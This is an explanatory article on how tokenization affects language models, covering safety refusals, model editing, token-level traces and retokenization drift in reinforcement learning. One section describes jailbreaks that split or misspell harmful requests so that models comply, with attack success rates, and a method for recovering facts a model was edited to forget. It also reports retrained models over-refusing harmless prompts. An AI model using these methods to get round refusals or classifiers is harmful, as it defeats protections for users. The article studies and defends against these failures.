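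Tokenizers whose tokens span several words could make repairs necessary for ordinary English too, and token healing would not always be enough. For example, a tokenizer might have a single token for "by the way". Token healing could then repair a prompt that ended in "by the" if "by the" were also a single token. But if the tokenizer encoded "by" and "the" separately, token healing would remove only "the" and leave "by" in place, the same failure as with "Hello, worl". Xu and colleagues argue that a robust solution to the boundary problem would make such tokenizers more practical.

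## Does safety training hold when the same request is split differently?

Safety training does not hold reliably when the same request is split differently. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck found in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) that models that refuse a harmful request in its canonical tokenization sometimes comply when the same text is tokenized differently. Since the wording doesn't change, the explanation has to lie in how models learn to refuse.

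### Why understanding and refusal can come apart

The usual explanation concerns the training data. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse using a comparatively small set of requests, all of which the tokenizer encodes canonically. Models can still understand and answer many questions split into random pieces or single letters. Geh and colleagues attribute this difference between understanding and refusal to scale. Pretraining involves so much text that the model learns the meaning of a string under many of its tokenizations, while safety training may be too small to do the same for refusal. With some tokenizations, the model would then understand a request but not have learned to refuse it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described the general pattern in 2023 and called it mismatched generalization.

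The argument also depends on refusal being a separate step from recognising harm. If recognising harm always triggered refusal, a model that understood a harmful request would refuse it however the text was split into tokens.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that hidden states at the last token of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the chat-template markers that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Changing the states along the "harmful" direction and along the "refusal" direction had opposite effects in a task designed to tell the two apart. Removing the markers without changing the requests lowered Llama-3-Instruct-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

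*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar separation between detecting harm and refusing in a multilingual model. The model's middle layers carry a harm signal that English and several Indian languages share. The change that produces a refusal appears mostly in later layers and points in an almost unrelated direction, so the model can detect harm in all of these languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others. The shared signal is fairly weak, though, and is stronger in English than in the Indian languages.

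Both studies make the premise plausible, but neither used non-canonical tokenizations, so they do not show that a model still recognises harm in a request that is split unusually.

### Changed tokens and changed spelling

A model can receive unfamiliar tokens in two ways. Someone with an open model, or a service that accepts tokens as input, can change the tokens without changing the text. Anyone else can change the spelling, which makes the tokenizer split the altered words differently, but the result is still the canonical tokenization of a new string.

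Requests in safety training normally arrive in canonical tokens and rarely have altered spelling. To look for altered spelling, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* and found no intentionally fragmented prompts. If those examples are representative, such prompts make up at most about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

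That limit applies only to alterations that the scanner detects reliably. The scanner caught almost all heavily altered test prompts, but only 53% of those with six inserted spaces and 30% of those with three. The companies that trained the tested models have also not published their safety data, which may differ from the public datasets.

Missing examples don't seem to be the whole problem. Li and colleagues tried adding them to the training of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, by altering half of the harmful prompts and pairing them with refusals. Preference training, which teaches a model to prefer the refusal to a harmful answer, gave no stable improvement in the three model families where they could rule out training set size as the reason. In the best case, the success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 28%, but four repeat runs with fewer training pairs gave rates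 between 20% and 37%.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data reduced successful attacks in three of five families, but it also made the models refuse harmless prompts. For Gemma-3-4B, successful attacks fell from 14% to 1.5%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6% to 67%.

One possible reason is that Li and colleagues seem to have altered only harmful prompts, which would make odd spelling itself a sign of harm. This can't be the full explanation, because the safe prompts in that test had normal spelling. All the training used LoRA, so a larger intervention might work better. Still, the results suggest that a model has to learn which fragmented requests to refuse, and that examples of ones it should refuse aren't enough to teach this.

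### Is it only a general disturbance?

Unfamiliar tokens might instead impair everything a model does, including refusal, in which case safety training would be no more fragile than the rest of the model. The benchmark results partly support this, since accuracy on harmless questions falls too.

The refusal rate on harmful requests alone can't show whether safety training holds. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying the same transformation to harmless requests and subtracting one refusal rate from the other. The difference, called the harm gap, is zero for a model that refuses everything and also for one that refuses nothing.

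They tested four models with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. In the altered version, look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters, and a template told the model that the text was encoded. This changes the text itself rather than splitting the same text into different tokens. The table gives refusal rates in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Altered: harmful | Altered: harmless | Gap |
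|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones on altered text, though it looks the safest if only harmful requests are counted. By the same measure, Mistral seems to have improved greatly. Unfamiliar input does not always weaken refusal, since it made all four models refuse harmless requests more often.

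Part of the effect came from the template. Zhang and colleagues put the same template around normal text and found that the template accounted for the loss in two of the four models, while the characters accounted for it in a third model. An experiment with non-canonical tokens would avoid this problem because it needs no template.

Their results also count against a strict version of the training-data argument. They followed one published training recipe from supervised fine-tuning through two further stages. The harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points on plain text and from 20 to 46 points on altered text. The gain from the later stages therefore carried over almost completely to altered text, but the original shortfall of about 35 points remained. The usual measure, the refusal rate on altered harmful requests, did not show this improvement and fell from 99% to 94%.

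Researchers could test whether non-canonical tokens weaken refusal specifically or disturb the model's behavior in general by retokenizing matched harmful and harmless requests at the same length ratio. If refusal is the weak point, the model should refuse fewer harmful requests but still answer harmless ones well. If everything is disturbed, its answers to harmless requests should get worse as it refuses fewer harmful ones, and it may start refusing harmless requests too.

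Researchers could also measure the internal harm signal when a model complies. A strong signal would mean the model detected the harm but failed to refuse, while a weak one would mean it failed to detect the harm. No published study appears to have run this combination of tests on retokenized requests.

### Edited facts that return in other tokens

Model editing offers a clearer way to tell selective failure from confusion. Editing replaces one fact in a trained model with another, while machine unlearning tries to remove a fact altogether. If unusual tokens bypassed an edit, the model would give the old answer, whereas if they only confused the model, it could give any wrong answer.

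Many techniques for editing facts in a model first locate the layers that retrieve a fact when the model processes the name of its subject. They then change the weights in those layers so that the same hidden state retrieves something else. That hidden state comes from the canonical tokens. Splitting the name differently produces a slightly different state, which may still retrieve the old fact.

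Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, tested six such techniques on five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, using six sets of factual prompts. They included only facts the models had answered correctly before the change. They gave each edited model the same prompt in 30 random non-canonical tokenizations and took its most likely output each time.

On average, 38.6% of the tokenizations brought back the old answer. The rate ranged from 19.7% to 58.9% across combinations of model, technique and dataset, so no technique came close to working for all tokenizations.

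The average understates the problem, because many random tokenizations fail to retrieve a fact even from an unedited model. On prompts about real authors, 70.1% of tokenizations got the correct answer from Llama 3 before it was edited with a technique called MEMIT, and 43.8% still did afterwards. The edit therefore reduced retrieval of the original answer by only about three eighths. Another 26.5% of tokenizations produced neither the old nor the new answer after the edit. Confusion could explain those results, but not why 43.8% produced exactly the old answer.

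Baser and colleagues also showed that someone without the original model can find out what it used to answer. Their search over tokenizations detected modified facts with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 84.2%. The old answer was among the search's five most frequent candidates 74.5% of the time. They point out that a regulator could use the same approach to check whether a developer had complied with a deletion request.

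A test with canonical prompts shows only that a model no longer gives the answer when the prompt is tokenized canonically, not that the model has lost the knowledge. This is a weak guarantee for open models, because users can choose the tokens.

The results do not give a general failure rate for unlearning. Four of the six techniques only edit facts, and the main comparison leaves out unlearning by fine-tuning. The prompts are also mostly about public facts, which a model may have learned from many sources. A private phone number that appeared once or twice in the training data might be easier to remove, or the model might be unable to recall it from an unusually split prompt even before unlearning.

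In a smaller experiment on Llama 3, Baser and colleagues tried two repairs. The first was to repeatedly find a tokenization that still gave the old answer and apply MEMIT to it. The second was ordinary fine-tuning. They measured side effects as changes in the model's answers about closely related facts, relative to a single MEMIT edit.

| Method | Tokenizations that recover the old answer | Side effects |
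|---|---|---|
| MEMIT once | 32% | 1.0 |
| MEMIT, 2 iterations | 14% | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, 3 iterations | 9% | 6.7 |
| MEMIT, 4 iterations | 4% | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2 |

Both repairs work, but they also damage the model's knowledge of other facts. Baser and colleagues consider fine-tuning less suitable for targeted changes, yet it did better than three iterations of MEMIT on both measures. They chose pairs of facts with very similar internal representations, so the side effects on a typical unrelated fact are probably smaller.

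### What the defences cover

The simplest defence is to accept only text, so that users can't choose the tokens. This protects hosted models against altered tokenizations, including those used to recover an edited fact. It is a drawback for customers who need token-level access, for example for fine-tuning. It also doesn't protect against altered spelling, or protect open models, whose users run the tokenizer themselves.

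A service that has to accept tokens can decode them into text and encode the text again. Geh and colleagues say this fully solves the problem only if the conversion loses no information. They object that different tokens can decode to the same string, and count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

The objection seems to concern accuracy more than safety. Re-encoding always gives the canonical tokenization of the decoded text, so it removes any unusual split. However, the text itself can change. The largest counts probably come from tokens that contain only part of a multi-byte character and become the same placeholder symbol when decoded alone. About 790 such tokens would be enough for Llama 3's total. Decoding the whole sequence at once would restore any complete characters, but an incomplete one would become a placeholder.

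Re-encoding also removes useful splits, such as the digit grouping that nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on addition and subtraction. Rejecting non-canonical input would be worse, because models often generate non-canonical tokenizations themselves. A service could reject a conversation because it contained the model's own earlier answer.

A provider can also have a separate classifier check the decoded text. The classifier has to encode the text with its own tokenizer, because the same unusual tokens that mislead the main model could otherwise mislead it too. For requests with changed tokens, this adds little to re-encoding. The main advantage of a classifier is that it can also check the answer, regardless of how the request was split. However, it requires an extra model run and raises some false alarms. Altered spelling can mislead a classifier too, and Zhang and colleagues point out that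 the false-alarm rate on altered harmless prompts cannot be inferred from the rate on plain ones.

Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave these measures out. For open models, the protection therefore has to be in the weights, although a determined user can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing. Geh and colleagues suggest making safety part of pretraining, but they have not tested this.

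Training on varied tokenizations is the more practical option, but the evidence for it is about accuracy rather than refusals. Steger and colleagues nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy on random splits, but when the splits were chosen to cause errors, models trained with StochasTok did significantly worse than those trained with uniform sampling. Someone trying to get past a refusal would also search for splits that work, so an average over random splits would be too lenient a test. Both the training and the test would also need to include harmless requests in the same varied tokenizations. Otherwise, the resulting model could refuse most safe prompts, as happened with Gemma.

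## What does a token-by-token trace show about what the model read?

A token-by-token trace assigns a value to each token in one tokenization of a text. The value may be the probability the model gave the token, a score for the token's influence on the answer, or a measurement of the model's internal state at that position. Researchers use traces to explain how a model handled a text, but they can misread even a correct trace because "what the model read" has three meanings.

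"What the model read" can mean the tokens it received, the string those tokens spell, or the content it represents internally. If GPT-2 receives 28254, 78, 11, 995, the tokens are "Hell", "o", "," and " world" (with a leading space), and the string is "Hello, world". The content is whatever the model has recognised, perhaps a stock phrase from programming tutorials. A trace with the correct token IDs shows which tokens the model received. It doesn't show the other ways to tokenize the string, and it gives only indirect evidence about the content.

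### A string that seems less likely than a longer one

In a footnote, Xu and colleagues report that after "natural language", Llama 3.2 gives the token sequence for "processin" a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ and the token for "processing" a probability of 0.788. These can't both be right as probabilities of text. Every text that continues with "processing" also continues with "processin", so the shorter string must be at least as probable.

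The trace of "processin" has two entries, `_process` and `in`, whose probabilities multiply to 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. That figure is correct for those two tokens in that order, but it leaves out `_processing`, a single token whose text also begins with "processin". Including it raises the string's probability to at least 0.788, about 58,000 times the figure in the trace, and lowers its surprisal from 16.2 bits to at most 0.34. Anyone who took the trace's figure as the probability of the string would wrongly conclude that the text was unlikely under the model.

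Using the tokenizer correctly doesn't prevent this error, because `_process` and `in` are the canonical tokens of "processin". The error occurs because the scored text stops partway through a token, even though the prompt, "natural language", ends on a token boundary. A researcher who compares several possible answers can therefore make the same mistake if one of them stops partway through a token, even when the prompt doesn't.

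### Surprisal on the wrong word

Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability of a piece of text, given what comes before it. Psycholinguists use it to predict how long people take to read each word, and many calculate it from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens.

Token values are hard to compare across tokenizations. With the invented probabilities for `_cat`, the one-token sequence `[_cat]` has a total surprisal of 6.8 bits, and the two-token sequence `[_, cat]` has a total of 12.3 bits. `[_, cat]` is therefore 45 times less probable, but its average per token is lower, at 6.1 bits.

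Even when the total is right, a trace can put the surprisal in the wrong place. In the example with the letters A and B, B follows A 30% of the time. If every text begins with A, the surprisal of "AB" is:

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token trace | 1.74 bits | 0 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Letter by letter | 0 bits | 1.74 bits | 1.74 bits |

The first letter is certain, and only the B is surprising. But the token `A`, rather than `AA`, already implies that a B will follow, so the trace records the surprise one letter early.

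In English, the space causes a similar shift. The token `_one` includes the space before the word but doesn't show whether the word ends there. Suppose a model gives `_one` a probability of 0.5, followed by a new word 80% of the time and by `self` 20% of the time. The word "one" then has a probability of 0.4 and "oneself" has 0.1. A researcher who takes word probabilities directly from the tokens gets 0.5 for "one" and 0.1 for "oneself", which total 0.6 instead of 0.5. The 0.32 bits of surprisal from "one" ending are counted in the next word, so a study of reading times could assign part of one word's difficulty to the next.

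In the proverb about the blind, moving the space before "one" into the context raises the word's surprisal under GPT-2 from 0.03 to 20.9 bits. Judged by the text alone, the space should make "one" slightly more likely, because it rules out continuations that don't begin with a space.

Oh and Schuler (2024) and Pimentel and Meister (2024) published algorithms for the surprisal of words separated by spaces. Vieira and colleagues consider their assumptions strong and propose the covering as a more general method. If π(x) is the probability that a text begins with x, the surprisal of any span s that follows x is

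log₂ π(x) − log₂ π(xs).

With these values, the surprisal of "one-eyed" equals the surprisal of "one" plus that of "-eyed" given "one", wherever the token boundaries fall. The researcher can also choose the span to suit the question, for example by including the space after a word to score the complete word. Vieira and colleagues cite reading-time experiments by Giulianelli and colleagues (2024), in which choosing the span flexibly gave better predictions than using a fixed definition of a word.

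### Attribution scores

An attribution score estimates how much an input token influenced the model's output. One simple way to compute it is to delete the token and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

Suppose a model labels the sentence "Unhappy guests left early" as negative with a probability of 0.90, whether "Unhappy" arrives as one token or as `Un` and `happy`. The probabilities after each deletion are invented:

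| Deleted token | Remaining text | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Unhappy` | guests left early | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| `Un` | happy guests left early | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| `happy` | Un guests left early | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The scores of the two pieces add up to 1.00, more than three times the score of the whole word. Both traces are correct, but each deletion creates a different text, so the scores measure different effects. Deleting the same characters under both tokenizations would make the scores comparable.

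Other methods use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in a token's input vector. `Unhappy` and `Un` have different input vectors, so their gradients need not match. In some of these methods, the scores always add up to a fixed total, usually the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a neutral one. An analyst can then add up the scores for the pieces of a word, but another tokenization may change both the total and the share assigned to the neighbouring words.

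These effects are inferred from how the methods work rather than measured in an attribution experiment. A related experiment examined training gradients, which measure the response to changes in the model's parameters instead of its input. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) split selected tokens in the answers of a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition. They compared the resulting change in the gradient with the change from using a different batch of eight answers.

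Splitting one random token per answer, about one token in 25, changed the gradient 43% as much as replacing the batch. Splitting the earliest possible token instead raised this to 61%, and splitting the latest lowered it to 27%. Methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples often use such gradients, so their results probably depend on the tokenization too. These figures don't apply directly to scores for input tokens.

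### Readings of internal states

Analysts read an internal state to try to identify what the model represents at a given position, for example with a probe or by finding the most similar vocabulary entry. Because the model processes text from left to right, the state at `Un` cannot reflect the `happy` that follows. Models usually assemble a split word at its last piece, so a trace that reads only the first token of each word may miss a word that the model has recognised. To compare two tokenizations, an analyst has to read the states at tokens that end at the same character in the text.

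Jain and colleagues found that the states differ even at matching positions in OLMo-2-7B. The alternative tokenizations share an average shift from the canonical state, but their states also vary around that average.

This variance became much smaller during training but did not disappear. Averaging the readings from many random tokenizations reduces the effect of the variance but leaves the common shift, so tokenization still affects the average.

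During training, the common shift grew in the final layer, but a change in scale may explain part of that growth. In Jain and colleagues' numbering, layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by a normalization step, which rescales the state. They measured the absolute length of the shift, so a larger scale would increase it even if the model treated the tokenizations no more differently than before. Comparing the directions of the states would avoid this problem.

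A reading also can't show whether the model uses what the analyst finds. A model may recover a word at one layer and still write as if the text were misspelt. Changing the state and checking whether the answer changes is a stronger test, which Kaplan and colleagues ran by removing the updates that resembled a country's name.

### When the log has the wrong tokens

A trace can show the wrong tokens if it was made from saved text. Many programs store only the text of a conversation and encode it again when someone wants to analyse it or train on it. Re-encoding always produces canonical tokens, which may not be the ones the model wrote.

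vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from October 2025, introduced the name for this problem. vLLM is a program for running language models, and its developers wrote the post with the team behind Agent Lightning, a Microsoft system for training agents. In their example, a model writes "HAVING" as `H` and `AVING`, but the tokenizer later encodes the same text as `HAV` and `ING`.

The problem is most serious in reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's answers and a trainer makes the tokens of good answers more probable. If the trainer receives re-encoded text, it adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model did not choose. Agents are especially prone to this problem because they work over many turns, in which the model requests a tool, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, usually as text.

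The post lists three causes:

- The tokenizer splits the model's text differently, as with "HAVING".
- Software converts a tool request into structured data and back, which can change the spacing or even correct the model's errors.
- The training and generation programs use different chat templates.

Chat templates can also remove the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *T1*. Such changes usually alter the text as well as the tokens. Dong and Qin constructed six cases in which a program reapplied a chat template and nine in which it rewrote a tool request. The text stayed the same in only two of the template cases and in none of the tool requests. Storing the final text would not be enough to reconstruct these inputs, even if the tokenizer always reproduced the model's own splits.

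A model's own output can also come back to it in different tokens. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model writes "having" as `h` and `aving`. The agent software stores the word as text and sends it back with the next request, where it becomes `hav` and `ing`. A complete record therefore needs both the tokens the model wrote and the tokens it later read.

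### How common is the drift?

Dong and Qin measured the part of the drift that leaves the text unchanged. They collected 2,048 answers from each of four models in three settings, decoded them and encoded them again. The table gives the percentage of answers whose tokens changed.

| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
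| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

An affected answer differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of all tokens changed in any setting. Most of the changes merged tokens that the model had written separately. Of 274 altered stretches, 201 were merges, 65 moved a boundary without changing the number of tokens, and 8 were splits.

These rates are probably lower than is typical for language models, because the answers were short, in English and about mathematics. Chatzi and colleagues found much higher rates in German with models about as large as the last two in the table.

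### Does it damage training?

The clearest report of damage comes from *AT²PO* (2026), a paper on training agents that search for information. When Qwen3 models were trained with an existing training program, training often collapsed completely at an early stage. *AT²PO* traces this mainly to re-encoding. In a comparison on Qwen3-4B, training was stable when the program kept the tokens the model had generated.

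That result is hard to reconcile with a controlled test by Dong and Qin. They trained 18 pairs of models on the same answers to GSM8K problems. One model in each pair received the original tokens, and the other received the same text with a tenth of the tokens split, more than 100 times the highest rate in their audit. The model trained on the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true average effect could be zero.

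Dong and Qin's planned analysis excluded two pairs and found an advantage of 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. They give more weight to the result for all 18 pairs because the exclusion rule favoured the models with the original tokens.

In the controlled test, the models trained on a fixed set of answers and used no tools, whereas the agents in the other experiment kept generating new text during training, and the program inserted search results and re-encoded the whole conversation. An early problem could therefore have affected the agents' later training data. Counting the changed tokens in the runs that collapsed would show whether such small changes are a likely cause.

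Yang and colleagues report a further improvement from keeping the original tokens, but they combined this with another fix. Their 122-billion-parameter model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and small numerical differences can change which ones. They recorded which parameters the model used during generation and used the same ones in training. Together, the two fixes reduced the average gap between the log-probabilities in generation and training from 0.021 to 0.013. The figures don't show how much of this reduction came from keeping the original tokens.

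### Why reweighting is not enough

Trainers often correct for a mismatch between two versions of a model by weighting some tokens more than others. The vLLM post argues that this can't repair retokenization drift, and Dong and Qin prove it for a very simple model.

Their texts have two letters, each either a or b. One tokenizer has a token for each of the four possible texts, and its model stores their probabilities in a single table. The other has a token for each letter, and its model has one table for the first letter, one for the letter after a, and one for the letter after b.

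Training both models on the text "ab" affects them differently. In the single table, it lowers the scores of the other three texts, and lowers the more probable ones more. If "ba" has a probability of 0.3 and "bb" has 0.1, a training step of size 0.5 reduces the ratio between them from 3 to about 2.7. In the letter model, training on "ab" doesn't change the table for the letter after b, so the ratio stays at 3 whatever the weights, and the two models can agree only if neither changes.

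The proof requires that "ba" and "bb" have different probabilities and that the two models have separate tables. In a real language model, training on one sequence also affects other sequences through shared parameters. Dong and Qin found a substantial difference under all five training objectives they tried, which suggests that the usual weighting schemes don't remove the effect.

### Keeping the original tokens

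The direct remedy is to save the token IDs when the model runs. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs for both the prompt and the answer along with the text. The server in the training system *Miles v0.1* (2026) saves both sets of IDs and the log-probabilities after each successful call.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives one rule as the remedy: "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." The training program keeps the whole conversation as tokens and decodes a copy only to check whether the model has requested a tool. It then adds the tool result's tokens to the original sequence, so the model reads back exactly the tokens it wrote.

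This works if the chat template leaves the earlier conversation unchanged when a tool result arrives. Templates from 18 of 19 model families passed that test. Qwen3's failed because it removed an empty reasoning block, and a one-line change fixed the template.

The rule applies when the program controls the model's input tokens. If agent software sends text and the model reads a re-encoded version, a record that restores the original tokens is wrong. In the example from He and colleagues, the model's next answer depended on `hav` and `ing`, so a trace that shows `h` and `aving` in the prompt describes an input the model never received. Their system joins two calls into one training example only if the tokens of the first call appear unchanged at the start of the second.

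Some agents also shorten their history by replacing many turns with a summary. A single trace of the full conversation then doesn't match any input the model received. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last such change as a fixed prompt and training only on what the model wrote afterwards.

Customers of commercial services may not be able to save the tokens. *Polar* (2026) points out that providers may return only text or structured data. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, OpenAI's public interface provides log-probabilities but not token IDs.

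### When one trace is enough

One could object that non-canonical tokenizations are unusual. Most inputs are canonical because the tokenizer produces them from text, and nearly all training data is canonical too. An analyst who wants to know how a model handles a normal request should study that request in its normal tokens, and results for artificial splits could be a distraction.

A single token-by-token trace shows which tokens the model received, provided that the log is accurate. It usually also gives a good estimate of the probability of a complete passage of ordinary English, because the canonical tokenization accounts for nearly all of that probability. One trace is also enough to show what a probe detects when the model runs as usual.

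But canonical input doesn't make every part of a trace meaningful by itself. The tokens for "processin" and the token `_one` are canonical, yet both give misleading values for strings or words. The reply is also weaker for text the model wrote, for unusual formats such as WikiText's, and for languages in which models often write non-canonical tokens.

A token-by-token trace is not reliable evidence that a model has forgotten something, since the edited models in Baser and colleagues' work often gave the old answer when the same prompt was split into different tokens.

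### Getting more from a trace

A useful log contains the token IDs of the prompt and the answer for every call, the log-probabilities, and the exact version of the tokenizer, since the IDs are meaningless without the right vocabulary. Storing the text as well makes the log searchable, but the token IDs should take precedence if the two disagree.

For questions about text, the analyst should score spans of characters instead of single tokens. Vieira and colleagues' beam search can estimate a span's probability in a model that exposes its next-token probabilities. It is slower than an ordinary trace, so it makes sense to use it mainly for the words or answers that a conclusion depends on.

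The analyst can repeat an analysis of attribution scores or internal readings under several tokenizations. The best ones to start with differ from the canonical tokenization by only a few tokens, because heavy fragmentation often makes the model less accurate. All the tokenizations should have boundaries at the edges of the word or phrase being studied, so that the analyst compares the same characters each time.

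The analyst should also check whether the model's answer changes with the tokenization. If it does, a difference between two traces may reflect the different answers. If the answer stays the same but a word's importance varies widely, the analyst should report the range of scores rather than draw a conclusion from the canonical score alone.
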